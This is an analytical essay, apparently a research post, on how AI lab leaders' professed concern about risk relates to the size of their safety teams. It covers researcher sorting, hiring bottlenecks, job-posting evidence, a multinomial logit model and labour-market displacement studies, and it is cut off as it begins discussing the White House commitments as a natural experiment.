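In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, mostly about technical safety work. They said there were many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Money doesn't solve this quickly, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. So organizations look for people who can work with little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. MATS presents these findings as impressions, not statistics, but they are fairly credible because an organization that trains juniors has little to gain from reporting that employers can't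 absorb them.

Employers also tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, although they often don't advertise such jobs. In the June 2026 snapshot, 46% of the roles had explicitly senior titles.

MATS's *Summer 2025* page, however, reports that 115 people applied to be mentors that year and 57 took part. So there was no shortage of people willing to advise a beginner for a summer, though some of the 115 may not have met MATS's standards, and leading a team at a lab is a much bigger commitment.

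The interviews also revealed an exception to the shortage of supervisors. Some larger, well-established organizations could have taken on more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them. MATS doesn't name these organizations. If a lab is among them, even an excellent senior applicant may have to wait for a post, and a more worried chief executive would add safety staff only by raising the limit.

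Not all senior safety jobs depend on researchers choosing between labs. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that his team had plenty of ideas but needed people who could build them into Gemini without damaging something else, which takes software engineering more than research. According to MATS's interviews, labs fill such posts mostly with engineers they already employ, since outsiders don't know the company's systems. A lab can therefore expand its safety staff with people who may have joined to build products.

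Labs usually have more posts for senior safety researchers than people to fill them. A leader who persuades one more to join probably raises the lab's safety headcount, but often at the expense of another lab or a nonprofit, since most senior safety researchers already work in the field.

### How one hire can create other posts

Suppose each senior researcher can supervise three juniors. A lab that hires a senior from a rival can then take on three more juniors from among its waiting applicants, which raises its safety headcount by four. The rival is left with three juniors who have no supervisor. If they leave or switch to other work, as most of Chris Olah's remaining team at OpenAI did, the rival's safety headcount falls by four and the gap between the labs widens by eight.

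In that case, the two labs' combined total is unchanged. If the rival instead finds someone with time to supervise its three juniors, it loses only one person and the two labs together gain three. This all assumes that the hiring lab will pay for the extra juniors. If it has money for only 40 safety staff, the new senior takes a post that a junior would have had.

Nobody has published the number of juniors per supervisor at the labs. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, and the previous summer's figures work out at 1.7. Many of these mentors also have jobs at labs and other organizations, so a full-time manager could presumably supervise more people.

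AI may be reducing the number of junior posts that each senior hire creates. MATS's interviewees said that experienced engineers get more out of AI agents because they notice badly designed code, whereas juniors often accept it. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic staff directed interactively were working six hours for every human hour. A senior researcher who changes labs today might therefore ask for more computing power instead of the three assistants a predecessor would have requested.

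A lab can also create a post because a good applicant appears. Farquhar and Shah write that they want to "hire excellent people and then adapt the team" to suit them. If that means hiring more people when more excellent ones apply, P depends partly on W, and a leader who attracts better applicants will fund more posts. But it could also mean that the team has a fixed number of openings and decides what each job involves after choosing the person. In an earlier recruitment notice, Google DeepMind promised to keep applications for hiring later that year, which suggests that good candidates sometimes had to wait for openings.

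Wiblin noted in his summary of the December interview that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. By July the team was recruiting for several roles in every area of its work. Hassabis didn't endorse a slower pace of AI development until September, so his endorsement can't have caused the change.

### What job postings show about demand

Job postings are the most direct public evidence of the posts a lab wants to fill. In March 2026, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson also counted 21 roles in OpenAI's chip project, which they put at 3% of its listings. That implies OpenAI had about 700 listings in total, with roughly 50 in research of all kinds.

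An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), counts safety roles separately. It sorted more than 3,000 job descriptions from 25 labs in May 2026, and the shares in the table are calculated from its totals. The last column comes from the job board of 80,000 Hours, which lists only jobs it thinks could help reduce the largest risks from AI.

| Lab | "Safety & Alignment" roles, May 2026 | Share of the lab's open roles | Safety, policy and security roles on the 80,000 Hours board |
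|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 | about 4% | 39 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | about 9% | 28 |
| OpenAI | no figure | – | 28 |

Google DeepMind has the higher share of safety roles mainly because it advertises so few other jobs. Google's existing sales staff sell Gemini, while Anthropic had 130 sales and related roles open. Excluding those roles, Anthropic's share would be about 6%. If its 48 trust-and-safety roles counted as safety, its share of all roles would be 15%. The percentages depend so much on which roles are counted that they are a poor guide to how much either lab's leaders care about safety.

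Open posts don't prove a shortage of applicants, either. A lab that hires 60 people a year and spends three months on each search will have about 15 posts open at any time, even if it has excellent candidates for all of them. If each search took a year, the same 15 open posts would mean only 15 hires a year. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports LinkedIn's finding that AI safety vacancies rose by 91% in 12 months. That rise could reflect more funding, slower hiring or both. LinkedIn's definition of AI safety jobs also covers a wide range of roles, from technical researchers to policy analysts.

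Telling a shortage of applicants from a shortage of posts requires knowing how long each post stays open. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page has a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which should make this measurable for those two labs. But a listing may disappear because the lab hired someone or because it gave up looking. Postings also leave out people a lab recruits privately or transfers from other teams.

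Job postings are hard to interpret, as OpenAI's show. Its alignment staff seem to have numbered about 15 since the departures of 2024. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, from a small job-alert service, found in August 2026 that a listing for an alignment researcher had been open for two years, since about when the Superalignment team's members were leaving, and one for a researcher in safety training for more than three. OpenAI may have struggled to fill these posts because researchers didn't trust it. But the ten listings open longest also included one for a data engineer and one for a software engineer to work on power management, and applicants for those jobs had less reason to care what Altman thought about catastrophe. OpenAI may instead leave some advertisements up permanently and hire whenever a good candidate applies.

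OpenAI also seems to have been looking for fewer people. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours said it had seen fewer safety-related postings there over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. Since the charity decides which jobs to list, its opinion of OpenAI could have affected the count. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter, later counted only seven research postings across ten OpenAI research teams. It suggests that the teams might be full or hiring privately, but considers it more likely that the company had turned from research to products. It also states that the alignment team wasn't hiring publicly, which conflicts with the two-year-old listing. The team seems at least as likely to have stayed small for lack of posts as for lack of willing researchers, though OpenAI's records of offers and refusals would be much better evidence than either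 count.

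## How sorting inflates the apparent link

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in safety staff could reflect what the two companies' leaders chose to pay for, or what researchers thought of those leaders. How much the distinction between these explanations matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the headcounts.

### Three questions behind one correlation

A shareholder predicting how a new chief executive will spend money might ask whether worried leaders fund more safety posts. A board that wants a bigger safety team would ask more broadly whether a leader's professed concern raises the lab's safety headcount by any route (the own-lab effect). A campaigner who hopes to get more people working on safety by changing a leader's mind needs to know the change in the total number of safety researchers across all labs (the field-wide effect). The correlation between concern and headcount is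 a single number, so it can't measure all three.

Sorting misleads a shareholder who uses headcount to measure safety funding. Suppose lab A's worried leader funds 70 safety posts, lab B's unworried leader funds 50, and only 100 suitable researchers exist. If the researchers don't care who leads a lab and fill the posts in proportion, A employs about 58 of them and B about 42. That gap of about 17 is close to the difference of 20 in funded posts. If they all prefer A, it fills its 70 posts and B gets the remaining 30. The gap is then 40, so the shareholder would think the difference in funded posts was twice as large as it is.

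The same researchers are part of the answer to the board's question. They work at A because of what its leader says, and some of them would be at B without the leader's concern. Adjusting the figures to remove them would leave out part of the effect that the board asked about.

For the campaigner, most of these researchers don't raise the total across labs, because B loses each one that A gains. Only people from outside the labs raise it. A transfer can still help, since people may work harder at a lab they believe in, as motivated agents do in Besley and Ghatak's model. A headcount doesn't measure that effort.

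### When the staff change the leader

So far, the leader's concern has come first and the staff have responded to it, but a leader can also become concerned because of the staff. Perhaps lab A has 80 safety staff and lab B has 30 only because A opened near a university with many safety researchers, whose worries A's leader later came to share.

This is reverse causation, and people easily confuse it with sorting because both involve researchers who care about risk. They differ in what would happen if someone persuaded B's leader to worry too. With sorting, some researchers would become more willing to work at B. With reverse causation alone, B would still have 30 safety staff the next year. (The founding of Anthropic fits neither description well, since worried leaders and some of their safety staff left OpenAI together.)

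It is unclear how often staff manage to change a leader's views. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, warns that this is probably far harder than people expect, citing the senior safety staff who gave up on OpenAI's leaders in 2024. However, the post also credits employees' support with keeping Sam Altman in his job in 2023. That shows that staff can affect who leads a lab, but it is poor evidence that safety researchers can change what a leader believes, because most of OpenAI's employees did not work on safety.

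A leader who speaks out about risk may attract worried researchers, who then press the leader to say more. A study that compared the leader's later statements with headcount would overstate how many researchers those statements attracted, because some had already arrived and helped prompt them.

### One warning, three outcomes

In a simple example without reverse causation, Labs A and B each have 50 safety staff, and neither leader has said much about catastrophe. Then A's leader publishes a long, alarming essay.

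In one outcome, A adds 30 safety staff, of whom 10 are new to the labs and 20 come from B, and B doesn't replace the 20 who leave. In another, A hires the same 30 people, but B fills its 20 empty posts with newcomers. In a third, A has no money for more safety posts, so the essay changes only who fills A's existing 50.

| What happens after the essay | Staff at A | Staff at B | Gap | Own-lab gain | Field gain |
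|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hires 30, B doesn't replace its 20 leavers | 80 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| A hires 30, B replaces its 20 leavers | 80 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A's posts stay at 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When B doesn't replace its leavers, the gap is 50, five times the field gain. The gap also overstates the own-lab gain at A, because 20 of the 50 are B's losses. When B does replace them, the gap, the own-lab gain and the field gain are all 30, so the naive reading of the headcounts is correct. A hired the same people in both cases, so the size of the inflation depends largely on whether B replaces its leavers, even though B's leader said nothing.

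The table doesn't contain enough information to answer the shareholder's question about funding. A's leader may have created 30 positions after publishing the essay, or the lab may have had 30 vacancies for years that no good candidate wanted. The own-lab gain is 30 either way, but in the second case the leader's concern created no positions. Similarly, B's leader might be trying hard to replace the 20 people who left, or might have used their departure to close their positions.

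If A keeps 50 posts, researchers can sort themselves a great deal without changing the headcounts. As A's staff leave in the ordinary way, the lab can replace them with more worried people, some of them from B, while B hires the people A would otherwise have taken. After a few years, a survey would show that researchers' beliefs closely matched their leaders', but both labs would still have 50 safety staff. Evidence that researchers sort themselves therefore does not by itself show that sorting has inflated a gap in headcount.

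Lab safety teams with long queues of applicants may often be in this position. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* expresses uncertainty about how much worse the next-best candidate for a post would be, but still prefers that labs employ people who care about the outcome rather than people who want status. If caring about the outcome leads to better work, A's leader has improved safety without adding to any lab's count.

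### Who moves, in a model of choice

These examples used arbitrary numbers of movers. The multinomial logit model, which economists use to study choices among several options, relates those numbers to the size of each lab. It assumes that every lab can hire everyone who wants to join, so it describes the supply channel when jobs are not scarce.

Let N researchers choose among several labs and an outside option, such as a university. The value of lab i to a researcher is V_i plus a personal part, which might include having friends there. V_i is the same for everyone and equals a_i + γc_i. Here c_i is the professed concern of the lab's leader, γ is how strongly researchers respond to it, and a_i covers pay, location and the rest. If the personal parts are independent of each other and follow a particular bell-like curve, the share of researchers who choose lab i is, by the formula in TFResource's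 *The Multinomial Logit Model*,

p_i = exp(V_i) ÷ Σ exp(V_j),

where the sum runs over all the labs and the outside option.

Now let the leader of lab i become slightly more outspoken. When c_i rises, exp(V_i) grows at the rate γ·exp(V_i), both in the numerator and in the sum below it. Differentiating the fraction gives γp_i − γp_i² for lab i. For a rival k only the sum changes, which gives −γp_i·p_k. Multiplying by N turns shares into people, so for each unit of extra concern

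lab i gains γN·p_i(1 − p_i),

rival k loses γN·p_i·p_k.

To find the change for all labs together, subtract every rival's loss from lab i's gain. That leaves γN·p_i multiplied by 1 minus the combined share of all the labs. The remainder is p_0, the share of researchers outside the labs, so

all labs together gain γN·p_i·p_0.

If nobody is outside the labs, p_0 is zero and the total number of researchers at the labs can't grow, however strongly researchers respond to what leaders say. With two equal labs, each share is a half. If lab A's leaders profess one more unit of concern, lab A gains γN/4 researchers and lab B loses as many, so the gap grows by γN/2, twice the own-lab gain. For example, with 100 researchers and γ = 0.4, the labs go from 50 each to about 60 and 40, which opens a gap of 20 with no gain to the field.

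The doubling is specific to a world with two labs. In general, the gap between lab i and rival k grows by

1 + p_k ÷ (1 − p_i)

times the own-lab gain. With four equal labs and no outside option, this comes to 1.33, because lab i's recruits come from three rivals and each loses only a third as many as lab i gains. With ten labs it is 1.11. A comparison among many labs would therefore give a fairly good estimate of the own-lab effect. It would be no better for the field-wide effect, which is zero in all of these examples.

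The outcome in which B didn't replace its leavers also fits the model. Take 125 researchers, 50 at each lab and 25 outside, and let γ be 1. Lab A then gains 30 people, 20 from B and 10 from outside. (These formulas are exact only for small changes, but the full model gives almost the same result, 81 staff at A and 30 at B.)

If every leader becomes more worried by the same amount, no lab becomes more attractive relative to the others. Researchers who would work at a lab anyway have no new reason to switch labs, and the labs together gain γN·p_0(1 − p_0) researchers from outside. In the example with 125 researchers, each lab would gain 10. The four leaders' shared call for a slower pace in September 2026 should have worked this way if researchers believed them equally.

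### How many researchers are outside the labs

The size of p_0 therefore matters a lot, and the available counts suggest at first that it is large. Of the 604 technical safety researchers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 519 worked outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That makes p_0 about 86%, and Anthropic's share about 7%. The 519 include researchers in university groups, such as the 10 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In the logit model, of every 100 researchers Anthropic gained by professing more concern, only 8 would come from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 92 would come from outside the three labs.

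This is probably much too optimistic. In the model, a lab draws recruits from each alternative in proportion to that alternative's size, so a member of OpenAI's alignment team is no more likely to consider Anthropic than a university theorist is. But Anthropic, with 7% of the field, attracted a far larger share of the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024. At the other extreme, if researchers chose only among the three labs, Google DeepMind would lose six people and OpenAI three for every nine Anthropic gained, and the field would gain none. The true gain presumably lies between these two estimates, but nobody has published the data on individual job choices needed to calculate it.

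"Outside" also covers both existing safety researchers and people new to the field. Someone who leaves a university safety group for Anthropic increases the labs' total but not the world's supply of safety researchers, while an engineer who has never worked on safety increases both. The count of 604 excludes such engineers, though the campaigner would care about them most.

### Interference between labs

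Statisticians call this problem interference. A simple experiment compares people who receive a treatment with people who don't, on the assumption that treating one person doesn't affect the others. If A's leader becomes more worried and B's doesn't, A is the treated lab and B the untreated one. B is a bad comparison because some of its staff move to A in response.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured interference in a large experiment in France. The government was paying private agencies to help young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. The researchers randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local job markets would be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which ones. This let them compare job seekers who missed out in areas with the program to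 job seekers in areas without it.

*Job Placement and Displacement* (J-PAL, 2013), a summary by a research network that runs such trials, reports that after eight months, job seekers who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than others in the same area. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas without the program, which left only about 0.4 points of the apparent benefit. An ordinary trial, which compares only people in the same area, would have counted the full 2.5 points as a benefit. After a year, even the difference between the two groups in the same areas had disappeared.

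The 2.1-point figure is imprecise. The losses also didn't clearly increase with the share of people the agencies offered to help, as they should if those people were taking jobs from the rest. Crépon and colleagues cite a British program for unemployed young people that had no significant effect on those who missed out, so displacement is not inevitable. Displacement was much worse in France's most competitive job markets, where people who missed out were 7.7 points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the program.

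Labs compete for scarce researchers, much as the French graduates competed for scarce jobs. By analogy, a lab should suffer most when a rival recruits its senior safety researchers, who are harder to replace than juniors. The gap therefore probably overstates the field-wide effect more for team leaders than for beginners.

Crépon and colleagues also point out that a policy could look successful even if its only effect was to harm people who didn't receive it. Something similar could happen between labs. Suppose the essay by A's leader persuades 10 of B's safety staff that nobody should be building such systems, and they leave the industry. A still has 50 safety staff, but B now has 40. A is ahead by 10 even though the own-lab effect is zero, and the field has lost 10 people.

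Companies that run experiments in online marketplaces have the same difficulty, because buyers in the treated group bid against buyers in the untreated one. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) reports a finding from eBay that estimates which ignore this competition exaggerate the effect by about a factor of two. In *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, Johari, Li and colleagues (2020) warn that the bias can be as large as the effect. Both papers compare treating everyone with treating no one, which for AI labs would mean comparing a world where every leader is worried about risk with one where none is. If there were only two labs and every researcher had to work at one of them, total staff would be the same in both worlds, so the error could be proportionally far worse than eBay's.

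*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effect, which reaches other people through market prices. It shows that a standard randomized trial can estimate the direct effect, but that estimating the indirect effect also requires knowing how supply and demand respond to prices. By the same reasoning, choosing at random which leaders became worried, if that were possible, would rule out reverse causation but would not reveal the field-wide effect.

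Competition between American states is closer to the campaigner's question, because we can compare local gains with the national total. In 1982, Minnesota began giving tax credits to companies that do research in the state, and by 2006, 32 states had such credits. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson (2009) first estimated their effect in the usual way, without explicitly including the cost of research in other states. A 1% fall in a state's research costs raised company research there by about 2.2% in the long run, which agreed with earlier studies and made the credits look effective.

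Wilson then added other states' costs to the analysis. A 1% cut in a state's own research costs still raised research there by about 2.5%, but a 1% cut elsewhere lowered it by roughly the same amount. These effects cancel when all states cut costs together, so the credits as a group added almost no research nationally, even though each state was right to think that its own credit brought some in. Some of Wilson's estimates of the national effect are imprecise, but the more precise ones are close to zero.

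A lab whose leader professes concern may be like a state that lowers the cost of research, which Wilson found mostly moves research between states. The lab's recruiters can honestly report that researchers joined because of what the leader said, but persuading every other leader to say the same might still add few people to the field. The comparison is probably too pessimistic for AI safety, because thousands of people would like to enter the field.

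### When sorting hides a link

Sorting can also make the link between leaders' concern and headcount look weaker than it would from funding alone. In the earlier example of 100 researchers and two labs, A's worried leader funds 70 posts and B's leader funds 50. If all the researchers follow Mark Xu's argument for going where safety has less support, they fill B's 50 posts first and the other 50 join A. The headcounts are equal, so a shareholder would wrongly conclude that the leaders' beliefs had no effect on funding.

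Probably only a minority of researchers choose this way, but they can still weaken the link a good deal. In the logit model, their γ is negative. In the earlier example, an outspoken leader moved two equal labs from 50 each to about 60 and 40. If a quarter of the researchers respond just as strongly in the opposite direction, the labs end up at about 55 and 45, and the gap halves. The average response then looks mild even though every researcher cares a lot about who leads the lab.

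Rivals can also hide the link by spending more on safety when they lose researchers. Suppose A takes 20 people from B, and B's leaders are alarmed enough to hire 30 newcomers, 20 as replacements and 10 for new posts. A now has 80 safety staff and B has 60. The gap of 20 understates both A's gain of 30 people and the field's gain of 40, and A's leader deserves some of the credit for B's growth.

A very frightening message may also put researchers off labs in general, including the one whose leader wrote it. If the essay by A's leader attracts 15 people who admire its honesty and drives away 15 who conclude that no lab should be building such systems, A's headcount doesn't change. A study of headcounts would show no response, even though the essay led 30 people to change where they work.

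Measuring concern by leaders' statements can also mislead, because researchers with inside knowledge also respond to what leaders do. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic partly over computing power that his team never got. A dataset that scored leaders by their statements would record this as a move between two labs with high professed concern, and it would count as evidence that researchers don't sort by professed concern.

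## How to tell researchers' choices from leaders' spending

A test has to measure something that the demand and supply channels affect differently, because a headcount can't separate them. The table lists five comparisons between lab A, whose leader professes more concern, and lab B.

| Comparison | If A's leader pays for more safety work | If researchers prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Posts advertised and filled | A advertises more posts, and both labs fill them equally fast | Both advertise about as many, but A fills them faster |
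| Sources of safety recruits | Safety staff move between the labs in the same pattern as engineers | Safety staff move from B to A more than engineers do |
| A new leader or a broken promise | Staff numbers change at the next budget | Applications and resignations change within weeks |
| Computing power for safety | A provides more in total | A provides no more in total, so each researcher gets less |
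| Offers to the same candidate | Many candidates get an offer only from A, and those with both take the better pay | Candidates with both offers choose A even for less pay |

If both channels are at work, the results should fall somewhere in between.

### Posts advertised and posts filled

Leaders decide how many posts to fund, but not how many researchers accept them. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board, comes closest to a count of funded posts. Between March 2023 and March 2026 it found 645 safety and security postings at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, 253 of them at Anthropic.

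Nearly half of the 645 postings asked for information security skills. The postings that asked for research skills are more comparable to counts of safety researchers. Anthropic had about 99 of these, and the other five companies had 140 combined. The analysis doesn't separate OpenAI and Google from the rest, so 140 is the most those two could have had together. The table compares these figures with the LessWrong post's estimates of technical safety staff for 2025.

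| | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google together |
|---|---|---|
| Research postings, 2023–26 | about 99 | at most 140 |
| Technical safety staff, 2025 | 40 | 45 |
| Staff per posting | 0.40 | at least 0.32 |

Anthropic has about 1.8 times as many technical safety staff as the average of the other two labs, and it advertised at least 1.4 times as many research posts. The difference in posts leaves a factor of at most 1.26 to be explained by anything else, including researchers' preferences. If 29 of the 140 postings came from Meta, xAI or DeepSeek, the difference in posts would explain the whole staffing gap. These figures therefore slightly favor leaders' spending over researchers' choices as the explanation.

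These figures are also rough. If Google DeepMind had 40 technical safety staff instead of 30, as one reader thought, the factor would shrink to 1.03. But the true factor could be larger than 1.26 if the 80,000 Hours job board missed many of OpenAI's openings. 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, and labs fill many posts without advertising.

The bigger problem is that staff per posting doesn't measure the share of posts a lab fills. The 2025 staff include people hired before 2023 and exclude anyone who joined OpenAI in 2023 and left in 2024. We don't know how many of these posts each lab filled. Suppose Anthropic filled 80 of its 99. If OpenAI and Google had 140 posts and filled 113, all three labs would have filled about 81%, and Anthropic's larger staff would come from its larger number of posts. If OpenAI and Google filled only 60, or 43%, researchers' preferences would more likely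 explain the difference.

Even then, a lab might leave posts empty because its recruiters are slow or its standards are high. Comparing safety posts with other posts at the same lab would help. If A and B both take 60 days to fill an engineering post, but A takes 80 to fill a safety post and B takes 150, the extra delay for safety is 20 days at A and 90 at B. Epoch AI's archive of job postings could supply approximate figures for Anthropic and OpenAI.

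### Recruits from rivals and newcomers

A growing lab gains staff from its rivals whatever its leader says about risk, so its recruitment of safety researchers needs a benchmark, such as its recruitment of engineers. Engineers are exposed to the same growth, location and share price but probably care less about the leader's views on catastrophe.

News reports and career records identify at least six people who left safety work at OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and one, Dylan Scandinaro, who went from an Anthropic safety team to OpenAI in 2026. The ratio is 6 to 1, compared with SignalFire's 8 to 1 for engineers. If we take these ratios at face value, safety researchers were no keener on Anthropic than engineers were. But one more move toward OpenAI would cut the safety ratio to 3 to 1, and counting the six uncertain cases among people who left OpenAI in 2024 could double it to 12 to 1. A complete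 list of safety staff at both labs, with their previous employers, would be much more useful than these well-known cases.

Such a list would also help to estimate the effect on the whole field. Suppose a lab hires 20 safety researchers, of whom 8 come from rival labs, 5 from universities and nonprofits, and 7 from outside the field. The field has gained 7 people, plus any newcomers who replace the other 13 in their old jobs.

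OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* welcomes people "even if your prior work was outside safety or alignment". This could mean that too few established safety researchers want to work there, or that the job mainly needs engineering skill. The advertisement doesn't show whom OpenAI hired.

Engineers whom a lab transfers to safety from its product teams need a separate category. Otherwise, the more than 100 engineers Anthropic plans to reassign would look like new recruits.

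### A new leader or a broken promise

Researchers can react to a new leader at once, while safety budgets usually take longer to change. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). If safety researchers think Kavukcuoglu worries less about catastrophe than Hassabis does, the supply channel should lead to fewer applications and more resignations within weeks.

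Too much else was happening at Google DeepMind to isolate the effect of the change in leadership. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that several employees had publicly resigned over an April deal with the Pentagon. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving with three colleagues to found a start-up. The lab had also been losing its appeal for years. According to the Zeki data that Nolan reports, it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. Anyone who compared the months before and after August would risk blaming Kavukcuoglu for a decline that began under Hassabis.

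Safety headcounts at Google DeepMind are also a poor guide to that period because a reorganization could lower them by about 90 without anyone leaving Google. In the same month, Google began moving the lab's AI responsibility unit of about 90 people to the division that runs its lobbying and public policy, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The unit tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a broad count of safety staff would include it.

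Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that some of the unit's staff asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused. These staff feared that the unit's move would limit their independence and their access to the people building Gemini, while Google denied that its safety work would suffer. They had a strong preference about where to work, but a headcount would reflect only the managers' decision.

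A broken promise is a better test of researchers' choices if it doesn't affect safety spending. OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team is a weaker test because it also left the team short of chips. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and there is no public sign that this decision cut safety jobs or pay. If applications for its safety jobs fell in the following months while applications for its engineering jobs kept rising, that would be good evidence that safety researchers respond to leaders' professed concern about risk. Anthropic must have those figures, but they aren't public.

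### Computing power and budgets

A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic can't take OpenAI's chips along. The computing power a lab gives to safety is therefore a more direct measure of its leaders' demand for safety work than the number of its safety staff, which also depends on where researchers choose to work.

Suppose labs A and B each give safety research 1,000 chips, but A has 40 safety researchers and B has 20, so each researcher has 25 chips at A and 50 at B. A's larger staff then probably reflects researchers' preference for A, since its leaders have committed no more computing power than B's. If A instead provides 3,000 chips, or 75 per researcher, its leaders are clearly spending more on safety than B's. One guess from the 2024 debate was that Anthropic's safety researchers each had more computing power than Google DeepMind's. If correct, this would favor the demand channel,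 in which leaders' spending explains the difference.

The public figures cover only total spending, not the share that goes to safety. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, and that its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At Anthropic's current rate, 1% of the total would be about $400 million a year, enough to pay 400 researchers $1 million each. Two labs with the same number of safety researchers could therefore do very different amounts of safety work.

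A lab that published this share would have to define it carefully, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests also improves the product. Computing power also depends partly on researchers' choices, because new staff ask for chips and a lab may provide them to keep a famous recruit happy. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, so each additional researcher may soon use a lot more computing power. The best figure would be the safety budget a lab set before it knew whom it would hire.

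### Several offers to one candidate

Stern's method of comparing offers made to the same person could also measure how much pay safety researchers give up to join a lab with a more worried leader. This would require data on the offers, including shares, and on the candidates' decisions.

Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. This provides some of this information, but only from people who chose Anthropic. If 50 people tell OpenAI that they rejected it over safety, they could be most of the 60 candidates who had offers from both companies, or only a tenth of 500.

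The labs also choose the candidates. Anthropic asks applicants a blunt question about money, and Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. If Anthropic turns away applicants who care mostly about pay, the people with offers from both labs will be more devoted to its mission than the average researcher. Comparing their offers would then overstate how much pay the average researcher would give up.

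Advertised salaries are no substitute for real offers. Inference Jobs' *Frontier AI Jobs* lists a job assessing severe risks at Google DeepMind in London for $136,000 to $245,000, and one on Anthropic's red team in San Francisco for $320,000 to $850,000. The lab with the more outspoken leader pays more here, but this is weak evidence against the supply channel because the jobs differ and salaries are generally lower in London. Pay varies widely even within Anthropic. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's jobs for specialists in preventing catastrophic misuse pay in the mid- to upper $200,000s, less than the bottom of the red-team range.

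### Following workers from firm to firm

When the same candidate doesn't have several offers, economists can compare what one person earns at different employers over time. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis developed the standard method in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (1999), which followed more than a million French workers. In its simplest form,

log pay = worker effect + firm effect + error.

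The worker effect covers whatever makes a person well paid at any employer, such as skill. The firm effect is how much more or less a particular employer pays than others would pay the same person. Separating the two requires data on people who change employers, because a worker who never leaves could be well paid for either reason.

Suppose safety researchers who move from A to B typically go from $800,000 to $1 million, and those who move from B to A go from $1 million to $800,000. B then pays 25% more for the same people. If B's leader is less worried about risk than A's, this suggests that B has to make up for something researchers dislike, as the supply channel predicts. If instead A has more safety staff only because its leader is willing to pay for them, A should pay at least as much as B.

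The method needs many movers. Suppose two labs pay the same, but movers' pay changes vary by about 30% for personal reasons. With 400 movers, the estimated pay gap would typically be off by 1.5 percentage points. With the seven moves between OpenAI and Anthropic counted above, it would be off by about 11 points, as large as many pay sacrifices that researchers have measured in other jobs.

These errors also distort estimates of sorting. If a few lucky movers make B look more generous than it is, the method attributes too much of everyone's pay at B to the lab and too little to the workers, so B appears to be a high-paying lab with less able staff. Andrews and colleagues (2008) called this limited mobility bias and showed that it can make able workers seem to avoid high-paying firms when they don't. In *How Much Should We Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (2023), Bonhomme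 and colleagues found that the bias was severe in American and European data. After they corrected for it, differences between firms explained less of the inequality in earnings, and sorting explained more.

One way to reduce the bias is to group similar firms, so that each group has many movers. This works for thousands of employers but not for four AI labs, because putting OpenAI and Anthropic in one group would erase the difference we want to measure. Li and colleagues' network of AI workers in the United States had 2,255 firms in 2022, and the best-connected firm had exchanged workers with 711 others. Four labs make only six pairs, and some pairs may never have exchanged a safety researcher.

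The method also assumes that people don't move because one employer made them an unusually good personal offer, but Meta's recruiting in 2025 consisted largely of such offers. The difficulty of valuing researchers' shares affects this method too.

Sorkin's *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (2018) takes a more promising approach for labs. It ranks American employers by the direction in which workers move between them, after allowing for layoffs and for how actively each firm recruits. If workers keep moving to a firm that pays less, it must offer something else they value. Sorkin estimated that such benefits account for more than half of the pay inequality that comes from differences between firms. Applying this method to AI labs would require more moves by safety researchers than anyone has recorded. Including engineers would provide enough moves, but the result would mostly measure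 what engineers want.

### The White House commitments as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one possible cause and leaves the others alone. To separate researchers' choices from leaders' spending, the event would have to make labs create safety jobs regardless of what their leaders believe. The US government may have come close to causing such an event.

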